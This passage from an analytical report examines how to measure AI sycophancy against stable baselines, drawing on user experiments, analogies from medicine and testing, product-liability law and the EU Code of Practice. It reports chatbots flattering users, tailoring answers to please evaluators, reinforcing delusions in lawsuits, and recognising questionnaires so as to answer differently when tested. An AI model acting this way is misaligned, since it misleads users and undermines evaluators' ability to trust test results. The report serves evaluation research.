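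There is also little independent evidence on whether models follow the rules. OpenAI said that GPT-5 included changes to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues report that it was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. This result is evidence against a broad claim of improvement, but it doesn't test compliance with the Model Spec, because ELEPHANT defines sycophancy differently from OpenAI. In Anthropic's own data, Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in others. Ye and colleagues conclude that outsiders still need to check both companies' claims of progress. To test compliance, outsiders would have to turn each rule into scenarios and decide in advance which replies break it.

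### What happens to users

Another approach is to measure whether sycophantic replies harm people. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. The preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 participants. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit where the community had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

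The table shows how people who got sycophantic replies differed from those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies varied in warmth | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, replies supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
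| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a warmer tone nor the supposed source significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the source for advice. An evaluator who measured only satisfaction would have preferred the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

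Other experiments support this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises a study in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A model that stopped complimenting users could therefore still distort their judgement.

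These studies provide the most direct evidence that sycophancy matters, but they also need a neutral baseline. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so their results don't show how much of the difference came from the sycophantic replies and how much from the critical ones.

Whether an effect is harmful also depends on who was at fault. Reddit users had judged who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody judged the real ones, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people thought and intended soon after reading a reply or finishing a chat, not what they did weeks later. Running a new trial with hundreds of people for every model release would be slow, so effects on users are probably most useful for checking which faster measures predict harm.

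### Needless disagreement

A model can also agree too little. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models which defer less to users also tend to ignore better evidence. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, and varied who suggested it. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. The user's opinion had about the same effect when they told the model that only a private grader would see its answer. Both results suggest that models treat the user's opinion partly as evidence, not only as a cue for what will please the user.

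In a further test, the model had first got half of the questions wrong, and for these the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as reliable. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus often kept a wrong answer even when the reliable source had offered the right one, so its lower rate with users doesn't by itself show that it is much less sycophantic.

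Opus may simply have been more confident. If a model is 99% sure of one of two answers and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule leaves it 92% sure, so it should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they also compared each model with and without instructions not to be sycophantic. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they made the models less willing to accept suggestions from reliable sources as well as from the user. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the four leading models.

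Ranking models by sycophancy rate alone can therefore favor the wrong one. Suppose 100 users are right and 100 are wrong. One model fails to agree with 5 of the users who are right and agrees with 40 of those who are wrong, so it gives 45 bad replies. Another fails to agree with 50 of the users who are right and agrees with 10 of those who are wrong, so it gives 60. The second model gives more bad replies even though its sycophancy rate is a quarter of the first's. An evaluator should count both kinds of error, as with abstention in hallucination tests.

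The table shows how two extreme models would do against each baseline. One approves of everything users do or make, and the other approves of nothing and never changes an answer.

| Baseline | Model that always approves | Model that never approves or changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer without the user's opinion | Passes if it also approves when users state no opinion | Passes |
| Rational updating | Passes if its probability estimates are sound | Fails, because it ignores evidence |
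| Human answers | Fails | Passes if every user in the test is at fault |
| Developer's rules | Fails if they cover undeserved praise | Fails if they cover needless criticism |
| Effects on users | Fails if users become too sure of themselves | Fails only if the study includes users who were right |

### Which behaviours count?

The choice of baseline also depends on what people mean by sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, who disagreed about its meaning, although nearly all considered it a significant problem. The experts rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). They gave the highest average rating to changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after a user objects. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21. Experts generally regarded subtle support for a user's opinions as sycophantic, but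 not subtle ways of sparing the user's feelings, such as a softer tone.

Ye and colleagues calculated how reliably the ratings distinguish the behaviours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of all 106 ratings had a reliability of 0.960, but a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184. These figures are compatible because averaging cancels out individual differences. By the standard formula, the average of n raters has a reliability of

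0.184n/(1 + 0.184(n − 1))

This gives 0.96 for 106 experts but only 0.47 for four, so a small team that writes a benchmark from its own understanding of sycophancy may measure something quite different from what another team would.

The disagreement is partly about what the word "sycophancy" covers. An expert might think that withholding useful criticism is bad without calling it sycophancy. Averaging the experts' opinions would produce a stable list of behaviours but wouldn't show which of them are faults. The experts were 88.7% in agreement that preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy, although studies of training stages give mixed evidence. Nearly half of the experts had written papers covered by the review from which Ye and colleagues took the behaviours.

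An absolute standard requires a definite rule, such as that a model should not abandon a correct answer when the user offers no new evidence. An evaluator can apply that rule to any model, even if experts use the word "sycophancy" differently or disagree about tone. But a single "sycophancy score" that combines abandoned facts, undeserved praise and gentle wording depends on how much weight its designer gives each, and the survey suggests that other experts would choose different weights. Publishing a separate rate for each behaviour avoids this problem, because readers who consider gentle wording harmless can ignore that rate and still see how often the model gives up correct answers.

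## How can a baseline be kept from moving?

A rule such as "don't abandon a correct answer without new evidence" is a fixed standard only if people keep applying it the same way. They may not, because what people count as an example of something can depend on how often they have recently seen examples of it.

### Why people's standards drift

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots each, one at a time. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students had to decide whether each one was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end, but for some students this share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing 50% blue dots didn't change their answers.

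The same shift appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed scientific studies were unethical. Warning students that blue dots would become rare didn't stop the shift, and neither did asking them to be consistent. Combining that request with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students made the estimated shift about 30% smaller than with no instructions.

When a flaw spreads through the market, examples of it become more common. Levari and colleagues also tested the effect of an increase, but only with dots and only on 22 students. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If people who rate chatbots behave similarly, then once most replies flatter, they might pass a reply they would have marked as flattery when flattery was rare.

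The effect doesn't always go this way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast it with a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, notes that the direction can depend on whether people get feedback after each answer. An evaluator therefore can't predict which way raters will drift and has to check.

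The word "normal" causes a related problem, because people often use it to mean something between the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as daily hours of television. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and a third gave the normal amount. For television, the average was put at 4.0 hours, the ideal at 2.3 and the normal amount at 3.0. For computer crashes per month, the answers were 4.8, 0.5 and 1.6. The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal in 14 of the 20 cases.

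In a later experiment, people saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. Both the average length and the best length influenced which length they called normal. So if chatbots flatter more, the amount of flattery that people call normal will probably rise, even if their ideal stays the same. A low ideal doesn't always do much to lower what people call normal, either. People thought that 28% of middle-school students were bullied on average and that 2% would be ideal, yet they gave 27% as the normal figure.

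A baseline can also move when new people take over the judging. Pauly (1995), in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the baseline, so nobody notices how much has disappeared over a century. Someone who starts using chatbots when they all flatter has no earlier experience to compare them with.

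### Bone density

Doctors face the same problem with bones, which most people lose as they age. They use two scores. The T-score compares a patient's bone density with that of young adults, and the Z-score compares it with that of people the patient's own age:

T = (patient's density − young adults' mean)/(young adults' standard deviation)

Z = (patient's density − age peers' mean)/(age peers' standard deviation)

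Suppose an elderly woman has a bone density of 0.68 grams per square centimetre. The mean is 0.95 for young adults and 0.68 for women her age, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. Her Z-score is 0, so she is average for her age. Her T-score is (0.68 − 0.95)/0.10 = −2.7, which is below the −2.5 threshold at which doctors diagnose osteoporosis. If all women her age lost more bone, their Z-scores could stay the same while their T-scores fell.

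ISCD (2023), an international society of bone-density specialists, defines the young adults for hip scores as white women aged 20 to 29 in NHANES III, a US health survey that ran from 1988 to 1994. The society recommends white women as the reference for men and for all ethnic groups. Clinics may use local data for Z-scores but not for T-scores, so a T-score means the same thing everywhere.

This consistency has a drawback. APCO's *BMD Reference ranges for the diagnosis of osteoporosis in Asians*, from a group of osteoporosis specialists in the Asia-Pacific region, warns that the American reference can lead doctors to diagnose too many Asian patients. It also describes the line of −2.5 as a compromise. Its designers chose it so that the share of white women with osteoporosis would match their lifetime risk of a fracture, about 30%. They therefore based the line partly on how many people would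 fall below it, but it is now fixed and doesn't move when that number rises.

### Growth charts

In the United States, a child counts as obese if their body mass index (weight divided by height squared) is at or above the 95th percentile for their age and sex. If doctors calculated that percentile from today's children, about 5% would be obese by definition, however heavy children became. The CDC, the country's public health agency, instead uses charts from 2000 that are mostly based on children measured between 1963 and 1980. It calls the charts a "ruler" and has no plans to update them.

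The table shows obesity rates at ages 2 to 19 from *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Children and Adolescents* (Noiman, Fryar and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows what would happen if the CDC redrew the charts from each new survey.

| Survey | Obese by the fixed charts (%) | Obese by redrawn charts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 1988–1994 | 10.0 | 5 |
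| 2003–2004 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 2021–2023 | 21.1 | 5 |

To keep its baseline from moving, the CDC had to exclude some data. It had five national surveys, the last of which was NHANES III, which also provides the reference for bones. Obesity had already risen among children aged 6 and over by the time of that survey, so the CDC excluded their NHANES III weights. Including them would have raised the 95th percentile and classified fewer children as obese. The CDC kept the survey's heights and the weights of children aged 2 to 5, among whom obesity had risen only from 5.0% to 7.2% since the late 1970s, according to Noiman and colleagues.

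Excluding data because of their effect on the result would be suspicious in most research, but it is easier to defend here because the CDC was choosing a baseline, and it still counts every heavy child when it reports obesity rates. In 2022, the CDC added curves to track children with very high BMIs. These curves use newer data but all lie above the 95th percentile, so the CDC's definition of obesity stayed the same.

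A frozen baseline still can't reveal a flaw that was already common when it was frozen. If most children in the 1960s and 1970s had been too heavy, their weight would appear typical on the CDC's growth charts. The CDC acknowledges that its charts are references, which describe how children grew, and that typical growth may not be ideal.

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a standard for how children under 5 should grow, as its *Child growth standards* (2025) explains. Researchers studied 8,440 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States who faced few constraints on growth, such as poor diet or infection, and whose mothers breastfed and didn't smoke. WHO published the resulting charts in 2006. When the same children are measured against both, more count as stunted by these charts than by the previous international reference.

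This method selects children mostly by their living conditions rather than their size, so it largely avoids assuming in advance what size is healthy. But *Effects of trimming weight-for-height data on growth-chart percentiles* (Flegal, Carroll and Ogden, 2012) reports that before WHO drew the curves, it also removed children whose weight for their height it considered unhealthy. To do that, it first had to decide which weights were unhealthy.

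### Linking one test to the next

Sometimes the test has to change. Schools can't set the same exam every year, because students would learn the answers. So test designers often repeat some questions from one year to the next and use them to link the scores.

The same method would work for a hallucination test. Suppose this year's models give false answers to 30% of the ordinary questions and 25% of the shared ones, which appear in both years' tests. Next year's models give false answers to 20% of a new set of ordinary questions and 25% of the shared ones. Since the rate on the shared questions didn't change, the models probably haven't improved and the new ordinary questions were easier.

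IQ test publishers, by contrast, regularly test a new sample of people and set its average to 100. A score therefore shows where a person stands among people today, but not whether the whole population has changed. If everyone gave more correct answers than their parents did, publishers would still reset the average to 100. They can measure the change only by giving the old and new versions of the test to the same people.

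Clinics do something similar when they replace a bone scanner with a different type. ISCD suggests scanning 30 typical patients once on the old machine and twice on the new one within 60 days, then calculating how the two machines' results relate. If a clinic skips this step, it can't compare the new measurements with the old ones and needs a new baseline. Clinics should also scan a "phantom", an object whose density doesn't change, at least once a week. If the phantom's reading changes, the machine has drifted.

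### Anchors for AI models

Evaluators of AI models could use a phantom too. For sycophancy, it could be a few hundred stored replies, some flattering and some not. An evaluator would mix them in with the new replies each time and have the raters or the judge model grade them all. If the raters marked 40% of the stored replies as flattery last year and mark 30% this year, their standard has changed. The same stored replies can link an old judge model to its replacement, as the 30 patients link two scanners.

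A frozen reference model can likewise show whether the questions have changed in difficulty. Suppose an old model sided with mistaken users 30% of the time on last year's test and 40% on this year's. The model is the same, so the new test must be about 10 points harder for that model. It might be no harder for another model, so it is safer to keep several reference models, with low, middling and high rates of the flaw.

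Rankings based on votes can also include a frozen model. To learn anything about a shared flaw, the platform would have to keep collecting votes on the old model's answers, because pinning its score, as Chatbot Arena's platform once did, only fixes where the scale starts. Suppose a new model leads the old one by 0.4 units and wins 60% of their comparisons. If all new models then acquire a flaw that lowers their scores by 1.0, this one falls 0.6 units behind and wins only 35%. If the new models also gain 1.0 from better reasoning, its win rate returns to 60%. The votes show only the net change, so a separate test for the flaw is more informative.

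An anchor is most useful when a flaw grows slowly. Each clinic is supposed to work out how much its measurements vary when it scans the same patient twice. If s is the standard deviation of that error, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so with 95% confidence the smallest change that isn't just noise is

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77s

For the lower spine, ISCD accepts an error of up to 1.9%, which makes the smallest meaningful change 5.3%.

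Suppose a sycophancy test has a standard error of 2 points, so changes below about 5.5 points could be noise. A developer releases five updates that each raise the sycophancy rate by 4 points, taking it from 10% to 30% in total. No single change is large enough to stand out if the developer compares each version only with the one before, but a comparison with the first version shows a rise of 8 points by the second update.

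The third kind of anchor is a dated human baseline, a set of answers that people gave at a known time under known conditions. The evaluator can take a typical sample of people and keep it fixed, as the CDC did, or select people in good conditions, as WHO did. For feedback on short stories, a WHO-style baseline might use experienced editors who had time to read the whole story and no reason to please the writer. Their answers would be a better standard than those of the writer's friends, who may praise bad stories as readily as a chatbot does.

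### How anchors decay

When a company retires a model that runs only on its own servers, outsiders can no longer ask it new questions. A model can also change while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did when it received five major updates in ChatGPT in less than a year. Open models make better baselines because anyone can store a copy. With other models, evaluators can at least save the answers while the model is still running. They can grade these answers again with a new judge, but can't use them to find out how hard a new question is.

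Fixed questions have the opposite problem: they stay available too long, and once public they can end up in the training data of later models. A leaked anchor is worse than an ordinary leaked question because it distorts the correction applied to every model. In the earlier example, suppose next year's models get only 15% of the shared questions wrong, because they have memorised some of them, but still get 30% of the new questions wrong. The evaluator would conclude that the models had improved by 10 points and that the new questions were 10 points harder, and would then correct every model's rate from 30% to 20%, even for a model that had memorised nothing. The ranking would stay the same, so the evaluator couldn't detect the error from it.

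Keeping the shared questions private helps, though evaluators must still send them to a company's servers to test its models. Evaluators can also compare scores on public and private questions, as Artificial Analysis did, and replace a few of the shared questions every year. But each link between one year's test and the next adds some error. If each link has an independent error of 1 point, a chain of nine has an error of √9 = 3 points, so evaluators should occasionally link the newest test directly to the oldest.

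Models may also recognise a test they haven't memorised. In the study that gave psychiatric questionnaires to chatbots, ChatGPT often named the test when it saw the whole questionnaire. Its extended-thinking version reported far fewer symptoms when given the whole questionnaire than when asked one question at a time. Old, famous tests are probably easier to recognise than new ones.

A question can stop measuring what it used to even if models don't recognise it. In Parikh's study, newer models resisted the question "Luna is the better choice, right?" but still gave way when a user stated a preference. An evaluator who had kept only the "right?" question as an anchor would have recorded a large improvement. Changing the wording is also risky, because a model's flip rate can depend heavily on how the user phrases the wrong answer. Evaluators therefore need to use a new wording alongside the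 old one for a period.

Human baselines can shift because people now use chatbots. Someone who reads machine-written text all day may start to write like it, and a paid rater may ask a chatbot for the answer. Chatbots could also change people's judgements. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies made participants more convinced they were right, though it isn't clear whether the effect lasts or makes people more lenient towards others. If it does both, people and chatbots could become more sycophantic together, and comparing them would show no change.

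Answers that people gave before chatbots became common are valuable as a baseline because they can't shift in this way. But they cover only the questions that someone thought to ask at the time, and some will become outdated for good reasons, such as new medical evidence. Evaluators then have to replace part of the baseline, and they can score the same models against both versions before they give up the old one.

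## Do laws and safety rules compare AI systems with their peers?

A company whose product has hurt someone may point out that its competitors' products are no safer. In American negligence cases, courts count this in the company's favour but don't accept it as a complete defence. European product law requires the safety people are entitled to expect, which may be more than any product on the market provides. The voluntary rules that AI developers follow rely more on comparison with other models.

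### Tugboats without radios

The best-known American case about carelessness in a whole trade concerns two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928, each was towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each lost the last barge in its tow. Neither tug carried a radio receiver, which could have picked up a storm warning in time for the tug to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

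In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit rejected the tug owner's appeal against a trial judge's ruling that the tugs were partly liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that careful behaviour is usually common behaviour, but that common behaviour is never the measure of care, because a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt "new and available devices". He wrote that courts must decide what care requires, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

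Custom is therefore evidence in negligence law, but not the standard. Later courts have applied the passage beyond shipping. An Ohio court quoted it in 1999 in a case about a train derailment, and a federal court in New York quoted it in 2000 in a cargo dispute. In the cargo case, an expert conceded that a trucker couldn't ignore temperature instructions just because they were missing from the bill of lading.

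Hand judged the barges by an absolute standard, so it made no difference how much other barges leaked. A vessel is seaworthy if it can do the job it has undertaken, and March gales are common on that coast, so a barge there had to be able to withstand one. The man in charge of one barge swore that it took in 12 to 18 inches of water a day, while its owner's agent testified that five inches made a barge unseaworthy. Hand didn't need to rely on those figures, because both barges' pumps had failed in weather the barges should have survived.

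The argument about radios covers only "available" devices, since nobody is careless for lacking a device that doesn't exist. Developers can take precautions against sycophancy. They can test for it before a release, and GPT-5 followed a mistaken expert far less often than GPT-4 did.

### What the law counts as a defective product

Unlike negligence, which depends on how the maker behaved, product liability depends mainly on the product. In many American states, a plaintiff who objects to a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, takes this approach. Its commentary allows an alternative that no manufacturer has ever sold, if expert testimony shows that it was practical. Floridi and colleagues similarly compare a product with what was feasible, not with the average.

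California also lets plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product with a shared flaw is more likely to pass this test, because consumers tend to expect products to be about as safe as others on the market.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which explicitly counts software as a product, also refers to expectations. It defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. People may be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability to keep learning after release.

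Under another clause, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. The earlier chatbot, which flattered 2% of mistaken users while its rivals flattered 1%, therefore wouldn't be defective just for being the worst. The better chatbots could still be evidence of what was possible.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, according to a correction published in May 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, ends on 9 December but still governs products placed on the market before then. Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary national laws.

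The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, so it doesn't cover every consequence of a hallucination. A lawyer fined for citing invented cases couldn't use the directive to recover the fine, but someone injured because a chatbot invented a lift's capacity limit might have a claim.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Showing that the company and its rivals never looked for the defect isn't enough. The defence also doesn't cover a defect that was discoverable but that nobody knew how to fix. Sharma and colleagues published tests for sycophancy in 2023, so a developer could hardly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable in a chatbot it released in 2027.

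The relevant period includes any time the manufacturer still controls the product, which it does if it can send out updates. A developer that learns of a flaw after launch therefore probably can't rely on its earlier ignorance. Member states may also abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if this serves the public interest, or keep existing national rules that exclude it.

### A chatbot whose rivals all flatter

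Suppose each of the five chatbots on the market agrees with users' paranoid beliefs in 48% of conversations. A man tells one of them that his doctor is poisoning him. The chatbot agrees, so he stops taking his medicine and ends up in hospital. When he sues, the developer replies that the other four chatbots agree with paranoid beliefs just as often.

| Legal question | What the rivals' equal rates contribute | What matters more |
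|---|---|---|
| Was the developer negligent? | Evidence that it took the usual care | Whether it neglected an available precaution |
| Was there a reasonable alternative design? | No rival provides an example of one | Whether an expert can show that a safer design was practical |
| Did the chatbot lack the safety a person is entitled to expect? | Evidence of what users actually expect | What this kind of user is entitled to expect |
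| Was the defect undiscoverable? | Very little | Whether existing knowledge would have revealed it |

The alternative-design test is probably the hardest for him, because he can't point to a better chatbot on the market. An expert might train a version that agrees with such beliefs in only 12% of conversations. If this version also contradicted half of all correct statements, a court could reasonably conclude that it wasn't a practical alternative. If it contradicted correct statements only slightly more often than the original, his case would be much stronger.

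He must also show that the safer version would have spared him. Suppose it agrees only in conversations where the original agreed too. If the original's rate is b and the safer version's is a, the safer version would have prevented a given case with probability

(b − a)/b

With rates of 48% and 12%, this is 75%, so the safer version would more likely than not have prevented his injury. If the safer version's rate were 30%, this would be only 37.5%, although thousands of other users might have benefited from the change. A court would also look at his actual conversations, so these percentages alone wouldn't decide the case.

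European law eases the burden of proof for some claimants. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its role in the harm, the court must presume the disputed point once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the company withholds evidence that the law requires it to disclose. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

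### Warnings and lawsuits about chatbots

American officials have already criticised sycophancy as an industry-wide problem. On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, about what they called "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, says they warned that such outputs could be "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. They also reminded the companies of their duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products.

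The letter defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, including by tailoring answers to exploit human evaluators. No recipient could dismiss the letter by saying that its rivals' systems were sycophantic too, because the attorneys general had also written to those rivals. But the letter is a warning, not a court's finding that any company broke the law.

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, in breach of consumer protection law. That claim compares ChatGPT with OpenAI's own statements about it, so it doesn't depend on how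 other chatbots behave. No court has established the allegations.

OpenAI did compare itself with competitors in its reply. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that "many other AI products lack". Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the protections are adequate. OpenAI made the statement to the press and may argue differently in court.

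Courts have so far ruled mostly on whether and how such cases can proceed. An influential early ruling came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother's lawsuit over the death of her 14-year-old son. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court treated the chatbot app as a product if the alleged defect was in its design, but not if it was in the ideas the app expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* instead describes the product question as still open, and notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

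In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight cases, five of which include wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", meaning that OpenAI optimised it to please and validate users. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and product liability traditionally doesn't apply to services.

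On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a suit against OpenAI for Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate to proceed alongside a state case for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Seeborg reasoned that whether the chatbot's behaviour caused her death is a separate question from whether it caused his. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the model was defective.

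A social media ruling may matter more. On 9 June 2026, a California judge refused to overturn a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harming a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes her court's distinction between harm from a platform's content and harm from its design features. Plaintiffs could argue that a chatbot's tendency to agree is part of its design. But the distinction is less clear for a chatbot, because its flattery reaches the user as content.

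OpenAI is still contesting whether these rules apply to it. In October 2026, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued ChatGPT isn't a product, much less a defective one.

### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission released a Code of Practice to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers "systemic risks", large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with these risks under the Act.

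The chapter's main requirement is an absolute standard. Each developer that signs the Code must define in advance which risks are acceptable, add a safety margin, and release a model only if its risks meet those criteria, even if a competitor's model is riskier. However, each developer writes its own criteria, so the standard could still be too low.

Some duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

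1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. On short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, and has no other reason to think it is.

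A developer can then skip independent external evaluations for that risk, and needn't give outside researchers free access to study it after the release. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, adds that the developer needn't publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. The developer must still do its own assessment.

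Not every reference model has passed an absolute test. A model can qualify if it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and a report was sent to the EU's AI Office. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model could meet this last condition simply because nobody has looked for the problem.

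A flaw that both models share doesn't breach the third condition, because it isn't a difference between them. Suppose an older model manipulates users in a way nobody has noticed, and its successor does so equally often. If the successor's capability scores are no higher, it could count as "similarly safe". The lighter rules would then remove the external evaluation that might have revealed the flaw in both.

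Under the Code, if the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. This protects the public only once someone discovers the flaw. The Code also doesn't require developers to keep using the same reference model. Small increases in risk could therefore add up unnoticed if each model became the reference for the next, although each would have to go through its own assessment before becoming a reference.

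The chapter covers the two flaws only indirectly. It lists a tendency to "hallucinate" as a possible source of systemic risk, and it lists public mental health as something to consider. "Harmful manipulation" is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The term means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it would rarely cover praise for a bad short story.

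Under another exemption, a developer needn't follow the Code's rules against model theft if anyone can already download a more capable model from another company. This is a sensible use of a relative standard, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a freely available one.

### When a competitor lowers its standards

Some developers apply similar reasoning to their own safety policies, which are voluntary. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy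 no longer commits the company to pausing development if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Supporters of such clauses argue that if one careful company stops while others continue, the dangerous capability reaches the public anyway and less careful companies take the lead. Critics fear that every company will then follow the least careful one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios argues that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

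The other conditions in the clause determine how far standards can fall. Suppose four developers block at least 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a fifth blocks only 60%. If the only condition were to stay ahead of the worst competitor, the other four could each lower their rate to 61%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

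These clauses cover severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and their reasoning applies poorly to flattery. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so the model with the weakest safeguards largely determines the danger. A flattering chatbot mostly affects its own users, so a developer that fixes the flaw helps its users even if no other developer does the same.

Some users might leave for a chatbot that flatters them, but this would rarely cancel the benefit. Suppose five chatbots have 20 million users each and flatter 48% of them, or 48 million people. One chatbot cuts its rate to 8% and loses a quarter of its users to the others. It now flatters 1.2 million people and the others flatter 40.8 million, for a total of 42 million, which is 6 million fewer than before. If nobody had left, the total would have fallen by 8 million, so three-quarters of the benefit remains.

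### Grading the whole industry

Outsiders can also grade every company on a fixed scale. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table includes two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
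|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
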